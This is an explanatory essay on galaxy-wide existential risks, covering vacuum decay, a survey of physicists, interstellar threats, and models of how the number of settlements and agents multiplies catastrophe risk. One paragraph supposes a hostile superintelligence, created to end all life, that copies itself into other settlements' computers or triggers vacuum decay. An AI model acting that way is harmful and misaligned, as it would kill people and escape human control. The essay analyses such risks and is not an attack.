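The Standard Model, the best theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, predicts that our vacuum is probably not in its lowest-energy state. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the model implies that a deeper energy valley opens up near 10^10 GeV. One GeV is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass, and 10^10 GeV is about 700,000 times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built. The vacuum is very unlikely to decay by chance in the near future, because its predicted lifetime is much longer than the age of the universe.

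The prediction depends mainly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. The vacuum would be completely stable only if that mass were below about 171.5 ± 0.4 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The two figures are only about one standard deviation apart, so the measurement is weak evidence against complete stability.

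Other ways of determining the top quark's mass give stronger evidence against vacuum stability. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) discusses a more precise figure of 172.57 GeV, which physicists obtained by comparing real collisions with computer simulations. That figure conflicts with stability at about three standard deviations, but it relies on the simulations representing the mass correctly.

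All of this assumes that no undiscovered particles change the Higgs field's behaviour at energies far beyond any experiment, and it leaves out the field's surroundings. *Cosmic Lockdown* (2025) models a field in an expanding universe that interacts with its environment, and finds that the interactions make tunnelling less likely. The environment acts much like constant measurement, which tends to hold a quantum system in its current state. One of the physicists involved told Lee (2026), in *A Quantum Bubble Could End Reality as We Know It*, that establishing whether this protects our universe would take a considerably more realistic calculation. Even if it does, it may not protect against decay that someone causes deliberately, because making a bubble above the critical size would not require tunnelling.

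### What physicists think

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the first structured survey on vacuum decay, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. Of the 105 physicists they approached, 20 replied, and 17 of those had published on the subject.

The first question was how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 45.6 per cent, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven physicists chose between 0 and 10 per cent, six chose 50, and seven chose between 70 and 95. Several of those who chose 50 meant only that nobody could know. Most respondents accepted that the Standard Model predicts metastability, but they disagreed about how far to trust it at the high energies involved.

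The second question asked them how likely it is, if the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven of the 20 answered 0 per cent, five answered between 90 and 100 per cent, one answered 10 per cent and one answered 50 per cent. The other two answers are unaccounted for.

The survey's reported mean for this question, 18.8 per cent, must be wrong, because the mean would be at least 25.5 per cent even if both missing answers were zero, and could be as high as 38 if both were 100. The reported standard deviation of 42 points is also too large, since 20 answers between 0 and 100 with a mean of 18.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 40. A standard deviation of 42 does fit the 18 known answers, whose mean is about 30 per cent, so perhaps two people skipped the question. *Vacuum Decay*, an earlier account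 of the survey on an internet forum, reports a mean of 36.3 per cent among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly. With so few people and such opposed answers, no average is very informative.

Of the physicists who answered zero, four argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have happened already, either in the extreme heat of the early universe or in some natural event since. Three thought the necessary energy was too high or that quantum theory ruled it out, and two thought an experiment could have only local effects. Those who answered 90 per cent or more argued that a sufficiently advanced and motivated civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested using particle accelerators as large as the Sun, or artificial black holes.

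Both main arguments are overstated. Strumia calculates that high-energy collisions between cosmic rays, which are fast particles in space, have never involved more than a few particles at once, whereas triggering decay would probably take about a thousand. A civilisation might therefore try something that has never happened in nature. However, the laws of physics also allow many things that nobody could ever build, such as a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. The observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

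The wording of the question may also have lowered the answers. A method that worked once in a thousand attempts would hardly be reliable, but it could still destroy a civilisation in which thousands of people tried it. Stone and colleagues note that fear of alarming news stories about existing accelerators led some physicists to decline to take part, and may have led some who replied to give lower figures.

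Four respondents suggested studying similar transitions on a small scale, for example in liquid helium. In May 2026, Kong reported in *Did Chinese scientists simulate what could be the 'end of the universe'?* that researchers at Tsinghua University had recreated the core mechanism of false vacuum decay in a laboratory simulation. Such experiments can test theories of how bubbles form but can't establish whether our own vacuum is false.

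### How hard would it be to trigger?

Strumia calculates that the smallest vacuum-decay bubble able to grow contains only about 500 joules, roughly enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. But to create it, that energy would have to take the form of about a thousand Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, overlapping in a region about three billion times narrower than a proton.

A collision between two ordinary particles has an exponentially small chance of producing this arrangement of a thousand coordinated Higgs bosons, however much energy it has. Colliding a great many particles doesn't help, because they create a hot fireball, and the heat raises the barrier between the two valleys. Dense matter also tends to hold the Higgs field where it is, because particles become heavier as the field grows stronger.

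Strumia speculates about making the Higgs bosons separately and sending them inwards together. They would decay after travelling less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so more than a thousand colliders would have to aim at the same point from almost no distance. *Destroying the universe* estimates that a powerful enough accelerator would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A greater problem than length is that each Higgs boson would have to be part of a single wave closing in from every direction, which collisions at separate points don't create. Adding more collisions to compensate would fill the region with debris and probably spoil the arrangement of the Higgs bosons.

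Tiny black holes might be another way to trigger vacuum decay. Some physicists have calculated that they would make nearby vacuum much more likely to decay, while others, including Strumia, find that decay would remain exponentially unlikely. *Destroying the universe* gives the sceptics an 80 per cent chance of being right. Making such a black hole might require particle collisions near the Planck energy, about 10^19 GeV, where gravity between single particles becomes strong. An accelerator that reached this energy with existing methods would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes a smaller hypothetical collider, the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system.

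*Destroying the universe* puts the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay at about 25 per cent. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the Higgs field is metastable. If it is, the chance of triggering decay is 10 per cent with a wave of Higgs bosons and 6 per cent with black holes. Together these give slightly more than 10 per cent for decay through the Higgs field. The post also gives an 80 per cent chance that there is another kind of instability arising from quantum gravity, the still unknown theory that would combine gravity with quantum physics. If there is, it gives a 20 per cent chance that somebody could exploit it, which adds a 16 per cent chance of decay by this route.

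More than half of the estimate therefore comes from the part that physicists understand least. The post's unnamed author knows of no detailed study of how anybody would trigger such a decay, and gives 20 per cent as a forced guess. The claim that the Higgs route is very hard has much better support, because it rests on calculations with known particles. A reasonable reader could put the total well below 25 per cent, but a figure close to zero would be hard to justify while quantum gravity remains unknown.

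### Dangers that travel from star to star

The other candidates spread through matter, machines or messages, so settlements would have some opportunity to resist them.

A single self-replicating probe would become more than 100 billion after 37 doublings, about one for every star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates. Stone gives probes programmed to kill a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation if somebody released them. That seems high for a civilisation that expects them. The probes in Stross's story attack planets that have only recently developed technology, whereas an established civilisation could watch for new arrivals and destroy them before they built weapons.

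The sequel proposes surrounding star systems with fields of debris. If a one-gram grain struck a probe travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the impact would release as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The probe could slow down first, but then the defenders would have longer to see it coming. Stone worries most about probes released into uninhabited space, where they could multiply unseen until there were enough to overwhelm any one system's defences. A galaxy settled in patches would leave large empty regions where this could happen.

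Engineered diseases also copy themselves, but Stone thinks they would spread poorly through space unless somebody deliberately spread them across the galaxy. On a voyage lasting decades, an infection would probably become apparent before the ship arrived.

Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that is more stable than ordinary matter and might convert it on contact. It could form under extreme compression, perhaps when neutron stars collide. If a small droplet of it hit a planet, the whole planet might turn into strange matter and throw off more droplets, some of which could reach other stars. Stone gives a 20 per cent chance that this is possible.

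Distance would provide some protection because droplets can't steer. If they flew off in random directions, only about one in ten thousand trillion would hit a star the size of the Sun four light years away. But a converted planet could release far more droplets than that, so distance alone would not guarantee safety. Stone suggests that settlements might detect approaching droplets and repel them with particle beams or gravitational waves. The danger and both defences are speculative.

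A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Stone argues that a hostile one could threaten the galaxy even if a friendly one already existed elsewhere, particularly if the hostile one had no wish to survive. For example, somebody might create it to end suffering by ending all life. To harm other settlements, it would have to send ships, copy itself into their computers or trigger some other catastrophe on the list. Settlements could refuse to run outside software and shoot down the ships, but they would have no defence if it found a way to trigger vacuum decay. A superintelligence would increase the risk mainly by making every other catastrophe on the list easier to carry out.

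In the sequel, Stone includes contagious ideas among the four most worrying dangers, although they were not on the original list. Stone means information that could topple any civilisation that understood it, or persuade it to abandon its moral aims. The idea could travel by radio at the speed of light, and its recipients might pass it on willingly. Settlements could protect themselves by not communicating, but they would then miss warnings of other dangers and news of ruined worlds that needed resettling. Separate civilisations might also discover the same idea independently.

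Nobody has shown that such an idea could exist. Human ideologies have caused enormous harm, but none has persuaded everybody who heard it, and distant societies with different languages, values and kinds of mind should be harder to persuade all at once. Stone worries that nobody may ever be able to rule out the possibility.

The last of Stone's four is travel faster than light, perhaps through wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space. An attacker travelling this way would arrive before any light from the launch, so nobody could see the attack coming. Faster-than-light travel might also allow travel into the past, though Stone gives time travel only a 10 per cent chance of being possible. No experiment has found anything that moves faster than light.

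### Would attackers or defenders have the advantage?

Several of these dangers depend on whether war between stars is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking a settlement is easier than protecting it with comparable resources, or defence-dominant, meaning that protecting it is easier.

Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. From this, Stone inferred in 2025 that destructive power would defeat any defence at the limits of technology. Stone's best example was vacuum decay.

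The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that destroying something is easier than building it. It doesn't show that an attacker can get past a prepared defender, and defenders have some large advantages when an attack must cross interstellar distances. Vacuum decay is also a poor example of a general rule, because it is already listed as a separate danger. Counting it again as evidence that lasers, probes and hostile superintelligences will succeed makes them look more dangerous than they are.

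One reader replied to Stone that a target could defeat long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. To destroy something from another star, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small area, so it has to know where the target will be. An attacker 4.25 light years away sees the target as it was 4.25 years ago, and a laser beam takes another 4.25 years to arrive. A space habitat that accelerated for those 8.5 years at only a millionth of the Earth's gravity could be about 350 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The attacker would have to guess correctly or spread the beam so widely that it did little harm.

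Dodging works for habitats and ships. Planets are much too heavy to dodge, and an attacker could predict their positions years ahead from their orbits. A civilisation that lived mainly on planets would need shields or a way to destroy the weapon before it fired. Dodging also fails against a probe that can steer, because the probe can find the target again when it arrives. But a steerable probe has to come close enough for the defenders to shoot at it. They have the energy and materials of a whole star system, while the probe has only what it carried or can collect locally.

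By 2026, Stone had changed position and thought that fundamental physics would favour defence. The sequel gives no calculation to support this, and says that the size of the advantage matters but is hard to determine. A settlement that could hold off an attacker with three times its resources would be safe from any single neighbour of similar size, but could still fall to an alliance of ten such neighbours, or to probes that had spent centuries multiplying in empty space.

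If defence has a large advantage, several of the dangers become local. Settlements could usually stop hostile probes, droplets of strange matter and invading fleets, though some might still fall. A hostile superintelligence might ruin the star system where it arose but be unable to conquer the rest. Faster-than-light travel would still be dangerous because defenders would have no warning, but it is probably impossible. Physical defences also wouldn't stop contagious ideas, because settlements would take them in by listening.

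Vacuum decay would remain a threat whatever the balance of weapons, because no settlement could fight it, dodge it or see it coming. An experiment that went wrong could cause it without any hostility. How many settlements could cause it depends on the equipment required. The energy in the first bubble is tiny, but Stone guesses in the sequel that the experiment would use at least the energy of a star, and asks whether it might take a hundred stars or a whole galaxy. Almost any advanced settlement could run the experiment alone if one star were enough, but would need the help of billions of others if it took a galaxy.

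A civilisation might also face dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Stone assumes that the list contains fewer than half of the real ones, and compares naming the rest today to asking an ancient Roman how artificial intelligence might bring down a modern society. As a rough check, Stone sorted 100 known threats from space by the decade of their discovery and found signs that the rate of discovery has peaked. This is weak reassurance, because most of those threats are natural objects and events that astronomers could find by looking, whereas a new way to destroy a galaxy might come from undiscovered physics, which settlements could hardly prepare for.

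## How does growth multiply the occasions on which a catastrophe could start?

Most catastrophes that could cross a galaxy would need someone to start them, so the risk depends on how many agents could do so. A catastrophic agent is any person, group, government, machine or self-spreading process that could cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe. The simplest calculation counts each settlement as one agent, with a chance g of starting such a catastrophe in a given century.

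The chance that a particular settlement doesn't start one is 1 − g. If settlements act independently, which is a large assumption, the chance that none of the N settlements starts one is (1 − g)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − g)^N.

When N × g is well below one, the answer is almost exactly N × g. The table shows the results when g is one in a million.

| Settlements (N) | N × g | Chance that at least one starts a catastrophe in a century |
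|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3 per cent |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | Practically certain |

The middle column is the average number of catastrophes that would start in a century if the first did not end everything. It slightly overstates the risk because a century in which two settlements would each have caused a catastrophe counts twice. At 100,000 settlements, the difference is half a percentage point.

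Up to about that size, ten times as many settlements bring almost ten times the risk. The chance of a catastrophe passes one half at about 693,000 settlements, and beyond a few million a catastrophe is almost certain. If g were one in a billion, the chance would reach the same levels with a thousand times as many settlements. A civilisation that doubles its number of settlements therefore has to halve g to keep this risk the same.

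### One planet with many people able to destroy it

The same arithmetic applies to people on a single planet, and writers have used it to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations if intelligent life is common. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) suggested that every species that reaches space learns to engineer its own biology at almost the same time, and then dies out when one individual designs a disease that kills everybody.

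Cooper's argument depends on a spacefaring species having many members and understanding its own biology. Stephen Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens* (2015), explains why Cooper expects both. Leaving a planet is so expensive that humanity managed it only when billions of people could share the cost, and the computers that make spaceflight possible also speed up biology, which then becomes cheap. The first draft of the human genome cost a couple of billion pounds in 2000, but when Webb wrote, reading a genome of that size cost about £4,000. Cooper expects at least one of the billions of people with access to such technology to misuse it.

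Webb thinks Cooper's argument depends too much on the human example. Aliens might not consist of great numbers of separate individuals, and their sciences might develop in a different order. This is a good objection to Cooper's explanation for a silent galaxy, which requires almost every species to meet the same end. It applies much less to a civilisation founded by humans, who number in the billions, and Webb thinks the argument contains a clear warning for humanity.

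Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, offers a fuller model. E is the number of entities able to end a planet's civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that the civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y).

This is the earlier formula with people in place of settlements and years in place of centuries. Each of the E entities has one opportunity a year to start a catastrophe, so over y years the civilisation has to survive E × y opportunities.

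Setting the formula equal to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) years, where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of two, rounded up. The mean lifetime is slightly below 1/(E × P), and is longer than the median because a few civilisations last a very long time. If 100,000 people each had a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median would be about 700 years and the mean about 1,000. With a million such people, the median would fall to about 70 years and the mean to about 100.

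Sotos predicts a median lifetime of decades to centuries for humanity, even with optimistic assumptions about people's behaviour. Half of the surviving civilisations with the same E and P fail in each median lifetime, so only about one in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. If each of the Milky Way's 400 billion stars had once had such a civilisation, only one would be left after about 39 median lifetimes.

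The prediction depends on E, which Sotos estimated with publication counts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. These counts are a reasonable guide to how widely a skill has spread, and anyone can check them. But they miss people who work in secret or for companies that don't publish, and they include people who contributed only statistics or samples to a paper. More seriously, knowing a field's methods is very different from being able to end civilisation with them. If only one in a thousand of those counted could do it, the predicted lifetime would be a thousand times longer.

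If 100,000 people have the power to kill everyone (E), a median of 100 years before one of them does so requires each person's annual probability of doing it (P) to be about seven in 100 million. That is about one thirty-sixth of the murder-suicide rate Curreri used in the red-button calculation. The prediction therefore depends on that many people having the power, but not on the population being unusually violent.

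The formula also keeps E and P constant. E would probably rise as technology became cheaper, while P might fall as governments improved their policing or doctors found better treatments. Webb, writing about self-copying machines, recalls Isaac Asimov's remark that the invention of the sword also brought the hand guard. The same could be true of diseases. The formula also ignores the possibility that survivors would rebuild, though a disaster that ended technical civilisation might still leave many people alive.

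Sotos treats each planet separately, which is sensible for a disease because it would spread poorly between stars. The model therefore describes q, the risk of a local catastrophe, more than g. A median lifetime of 100 years means a q of 50 per cent per century, but a civilisation with many such planets could replace the ones it lost. To raise g, the same people would need something that could cross between stars and defeat every settlement's defences.

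### From one planet to a galaxy

For catastrophes that can cross between stars, the risk depends on the number of settlements multiplied by the number of centuries they last. If each settlement has an independent chance g per century of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe, the chance that at least one of N settlements starts one within T centuries is 1 − (1 − g)^(N × T). Ten settlements that last 100 centuries face the same risk as 1,000 settlements that last one century, because both accumulate 1,000 settlement-centuries.

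This is why Ord's 100 billion settled systems would face so much risk in every century. To keep its total risk down to 1 per cent per century, the civilisation would have to limit each system's share to one 100-billionth of that, or one in ten trillion. Ord thinks humanity might reach 1 per cent per century within a few centuries without great difficulty, but he is much less sure that the smaller figure is possible.

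Ord adds that only the objective probability has to be so low, and nobody needs to be 99.999999999 per cent confident of having achieved it. Suppose physicists are 99 per cent sure that an experiment is harmless, and they are right. It will then be harmless at all 100 billion systems, and their remaining doubt doesn't become a separate 1 per cent risk at each one. If they are wrong, having 100 billion systems makes the mistake much worse.

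A civilisation could make each new settlement safer than the one before, instead of bringing every settlement down to the same tiny risk. If each were 1 per cent safer than its predecessor, their combined risk would never exceed 100 times that of the first, however many there were. But the thousandth settlement would already have to be about 23,000 times safer than the first. Ord calls this a huge challenge for a civilisation that adds billions of places within a few centuries.

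A civilisation that met Ord's figure might still not survive long enough to fill the galaxy. Suppose settlers spread from the centre of the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light, founding settlements in proportion to the area they had covered. After 500,000 years, they would reach the edge and have 100 billion settlements. By then, they would have accumulated about 170 trillion settlement-centuries. At a risk of one in ten trillion for each, or 1 per cent per century for the full galaxy, they should expect about 17 galaxy-wide catastrophes over those 5,000 centuries, and the first would be enough to stop them.

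### People, governments or machines?

These figures count star systems, and they would be far worse if we should be counting individual people instead. With 10 billion people in each of 100 billion systems, the galaxy would have 10^21 inhabitants. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent per century would then require each person's average chance of starting a catastrophe in that time to be one in 10^23.

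In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that for almost any terrible act, some small fraction of people would choose to commit it, so a large enough population with the means to act will contain some of them. He imagines a history in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never use one, but some would, out of hatred, for revenge, for extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

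The more damage a weapon does with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Home-made nuclear bombs would ruin civilisation only if hundreds of people used them, because each might destroy one city. Bostrom compares them with a biological weapon that takes a five-person team a year to make, but kills billions after a single release. Although this weapon is much harder to make, he expects that it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. A galaxy-wide catastrophe would also need only one success, so causing it could be far beyond the ability of almost everyone and still be likely in a population of 10^21.

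Bostrom's argument assumes that governments can't reliably watch and stop small groups, and that they have no dependable way to cooperate on global problems. He leaves open whether any technology will prove dangerous enough to devastate civilisation. He would count the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, and both are well short of extinction. The argument is therefore better evidence that population size affects the risk of serious attacks in general than that it affects the risk of the much rarer attacks that nobody survives.

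Ord is inclined to think that population doesn't affect the risk in the same way as the number of star systems. In a well-governed system, other people can stop even the most irresponsible or unluckiest citizen, so doubling the population would not double the chance that the system triggered vacuum decay. But no authority governs the systems in the way that a government governs its citizens. One system might decide not to make safety a priority, so the galaxy may be only as safe as its worst system.

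The history of nuclear weapons so far supports Ord's argument. The world's population has more than tripled since 1945, but only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had one. The main reason is that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and fairly easy to control. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Ord's argument fails if something that fits in a garage can trigger vacuum decay, but if it takes an accelerator the size of a solar system, a government should find that even easier to notice than a uranium plant.

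How much population growth raises the risk depends on how reliably the authorities stop citizens who try to start a catastrophe. Suppose a system has 10 billion people, and one in a billion of them tries to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe in a given century, which makes ten attempts. Suppose the government itself has a one in 10,000 chance of starting one. If the authorities stop all but one in a million of the citizens' attempts, citizens add only one in 100,000 to the risk, and doubling the population raises the system's total risk by 9 per cent. If the authorities stop 99 per cent of attempts, which would be an excellent record against ordinary crime, the risk from citizens is close to one in ten. That is far larger than the risk from the government, so doubling the population nearly doubles the total.

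To reach Ord's figure of one in ten trillion per system, the authorities would have to stop all but one in 100 trillion of these attempts, and the government itself would have to be almost perfectly safe. No police force could show that it had met this standard. Making the attempts physically impossible for individuals would be more realistic, for example by controlling a material or machine that every attempt needs.

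There may also be an apocalyptic residual among governments. If one government in a billion were willing to ignore a danger to the whole galaxy, a civilisation with 100 billion systems, each with its own government, would contain about 100 such governments. They would be harder to stop than individuals because each would control its own police, laboratories and energy supply.

A small number of governments can be dangerous even if none of them is unusual. Bostrom points out that having a few leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be alarming if only one in a million such leaders would ever do it. The danger is much greater if ordinary leaders have a strong reason to strike, such as fear that the other side will strike first. Such leaders may strike without the very strange motives that individuals in the apocalyptic residual need.

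Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates the risk from nuclear-armed states with a survival model much like Sotos's. The annual risk is the number of dangerous incidents per year multiplied by the chance that an incident leads to nuclear war. Alfano counts seven incidents between 1950 and 1991, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, or roughly one every six years, and another in 1995. If each of the first seven had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, the annual risk in that period was about 1.7 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it was 0.17 per cent.

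Nobody knows what this chance is, and Alfano acknowledges that the results mainly reflect the values chosen for it. If half of all dangerous incidents had remained secret, the estimated risk would double. Alfano estimates a risk of 0.1 to 2 per cent per year for states that keep their weapons on high alert. If the risk stayed constant within that range, the median time to nuclear war would be between 35 and 700 years. Nuclear war would not necessarily end civilisation, so these times are not directly comparable with the lifetimes that Sotos predicts.

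The danger per agent can vary greatly. Alfano's range, divided equally among nine states, is between one in 9,000 and one in 450 per state per year. In the earlier example with 100,000 skilled individuals, the chance for each was about one in 14 million. Nine governments could therefore start disasters about as often as 100,000 individuals, or more often. Estimating the overall risk requires knowing roughly how likely each agent is to start a disaster, as well as how many agents there are.

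War also requires at least two sides, so the number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs of states. Nine states make 36 pairs, while 100 would make 4,950. If every settlement could fight every other, the risk of war might grow roughly with the square of N, much faster than the N × g in the basic formula. Interstellar distances probably prevent such fast growth. If each settlement has serious disputes only with its six or so nearest neighbours, the number of hostile pairs grows in proportion to N.

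The risk from machines is harder to estimate from their number, because a million copies of one program don't make a million separate decisions. If a design flaw causes failures only in certain circumstances, every copy in those circumstances will fail in the same way. More copies still increase the danger because together they encounter more circumstances, but a thousand copies doing identical work may be little more dangerous than one. If each copy can fail separately, for example through a worn part, each adds to the risk much as another person would.

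The actors that matter are those who could start a catastrophe without anyone else being able to prevent it. A machine that can't act without a government's approval adds little to that government's risk. Millions of citizens might add almost no risk under one government but each be a separate source of risk under another, depending on what they can build and how well the authorities can watch them. Self-copying probes are a particular problem because they can multiply in empty star systems that have no government.

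### Accidents and deliberate acts

Good intentions don't prevent accidents. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield six megatons, or eight at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

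Bostrom compares this with an earlier calculation. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about the lithium and not the atmosphere.

The risk of such accidents depends less on the number of people than on the number of new and extreme experiments. A system with 100 billion people and one giant accelerator might run fewer such experiments than ten small systems with one accelerator each. Repeating an experiment adds risk only if the outcome can vary between runs. An experiment that either always destroys the galaxy or never does is no more dangerous when repeated, but if each run has a small random chance of triggering vacuum decay, every run adds to the danger, and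 other people's safe runs are only limited reassurance.

Rivalry can lead people to risk a disaster that nobody wants. Bostrom imagines that the calculations before the first nuclear test had given a 1 per cent chance of setting fire to the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the project might have gone ahead anyway because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. A single authority over both sides could have waited. More settlements therefore mean more possible rivals as well as more laboratories. After a rival around another star decided whether to wait, a settlement could not check its decision for years.

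People can also deliberately seek out dangerous possibilities that chance would be unlikely to produce, which further weakens the argument that nature would already have triggered vacuum decay if anything could. Nielsen considers a similar argument about a hypothetical form of water that would turn all ordinary water into more of itself. Such a form could be easy to make and still never have appeared by chance, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion would try only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water deeply could concentrate on the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random.

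Someone might look for simple and immensely destructive methods out of curiosity rather than malice. Nielsen is tempted, as a scientist, to try to prove that such methods exist, and suspects that many other scientists are too, though he thinks they should resist. A growing civilisation will have more scientists, and so more people curious enough to look and able to recognise what they have found.

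Knowledge can also raise the risk suddenly. Nielsen describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one and would have little reason to think their world could burn. But magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that might destroy everything it reached. That catastrophe would be local, but a discovery in physics could raise g just as abruptly, without warning, even after centuries of safety.

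## At what size do the two effects balance?

Each new settlement makes it less likely that all settlements will fail separately, but more likely that one will start a galaxy-wide catastrophe. The model that Ord added to his June 2025 reply to Stone combines these effects to find the safest number of settlements.

Ord assumes that the local risk q and the galaxy-wide risk g are constant, the same for every planet and unaffected by events elsewhere. He also assumes that if at least one planet survives the century, the survivors can restore all the others before the next century begins.

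To survive a century, the civilisation must avoid both losing every settlement separately and starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each, 1 − q^N and (1 − g)^N, gives its chance of survival, so the chance that it ends in that century is

1 − (1 − q^N)(1 − g)^N.

When both dangers are small, this is very close to q^N + N × g. Ord set q at 10 per cent and g at one in a million, and said he picked the numbers arbitrarily.

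| Settlements (N) | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 in a million | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 2 in a million | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 15 in a million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
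| 100 | Practically zero | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |

The total risk is lowest with six settlements. Adding a sixth settlement lowers local risk by nine in a million and raises galaxy-wide risk by one in a million. Adding a seventh raises galaxy-wide risk by the same amount but lowers local risk by only 0.9 in a million.

On Ord's figures, a civilisation that grows beyond six settlements remains safer than a single planet until it is very large. Its risk returns to 1 per cent, the level for two planets, at about 10,000 settlements, and reaches 10 per cent, the level for one planet, at about 105,000. Even that is less than a millionth of the number of stars in the Milky Way.

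### Why the safest number is so small

To find the minimum for any q and g, suppose for a moment that N can take fractional values. As N increases, q^N falls at a rate of q^N × ln(1/q), where ln is the natural logarithm, and N × g rises at a rate of g. The total is lowest when these rates are equal:

q^N × ln(1/q) = g.

Solving for N gives the safest number of settlements, N*:

N* = ln(ln(1/q)/g) / ln(1/q).

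With Ord's figures, N* is 6.36, and six settlements are slightly safer than seven. If q stays at 10 per cent, each tenfold reduction in g adds exactly one to N*, so the safest number is about 12 if g is 10^-12 and about 20 if g is 10^-20. At 10^-20, the average wait for a galaxy-wide catastrophe would be 100 billion years in a galaxy with 100 billion settlements, but 20 settlements would still be safer.

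The number changes slowly because redundancy improves exponentially. Each extra settlement makes it ten times less likely that all of them fail separately, so almost no local risk remains after the first few. But every settlement adds the same amount of galaxy-wide risk, g.

The safest number depends more on how fragile the settlements are:

| Chance of local catastrophe per century (q) | Safest N if g is 10^-6 | Safest N if g is 10^-12 | Safest N if g is 10^-20 |
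|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 per cent | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 19 | 39 | 66 |
| 90 per cent | 110 | 241 | 416 |

Even if nine in ten settlements failed every century, the safest civilisation would have only a few hundred. If q and g are both small, a second settlement reduces the total risk only if a settlement is more likely to suffer a local catastrophe (q) than to start a galaxy-wide one (g).

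### The same problem in engineering

Electrical engineers faced a similar choice when deciding whether to connect components in parallel. A component such as a diode can fail open, which blocks all current, or fail short, which lets current through when it shouldn't. If one of two parallel diodes fails open, the other can still carry the current, much as the rest of a civilisation can survive a local catastrophe. If one fails short, the other can't stop the current, so the whole circuit fails, as in a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Price (1960), in *Reliability of Parallel Electronic Components*, derived equations for whether a parallel connection makes a circuit more or less reliable, given the probability of each kind of failure.

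Later work looked for the best number of components. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with finding the optimum number of redundant units when units can fail in two ways. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) covers a more general system of n components, which works as long as fewer than k of them fail closed, like a switch stuck on, and fewer than n − k + 1 fail open. If k is one, the system has the same structure as Ord's model, because a single closed failure is fatal, while open failures are fatal only if all n components fail open.

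In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains the trade-off with an example from the political scientist Scott Sagan. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Sagan's main concern was nuclear security, and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* he warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the risks the guards were meant to reduce.

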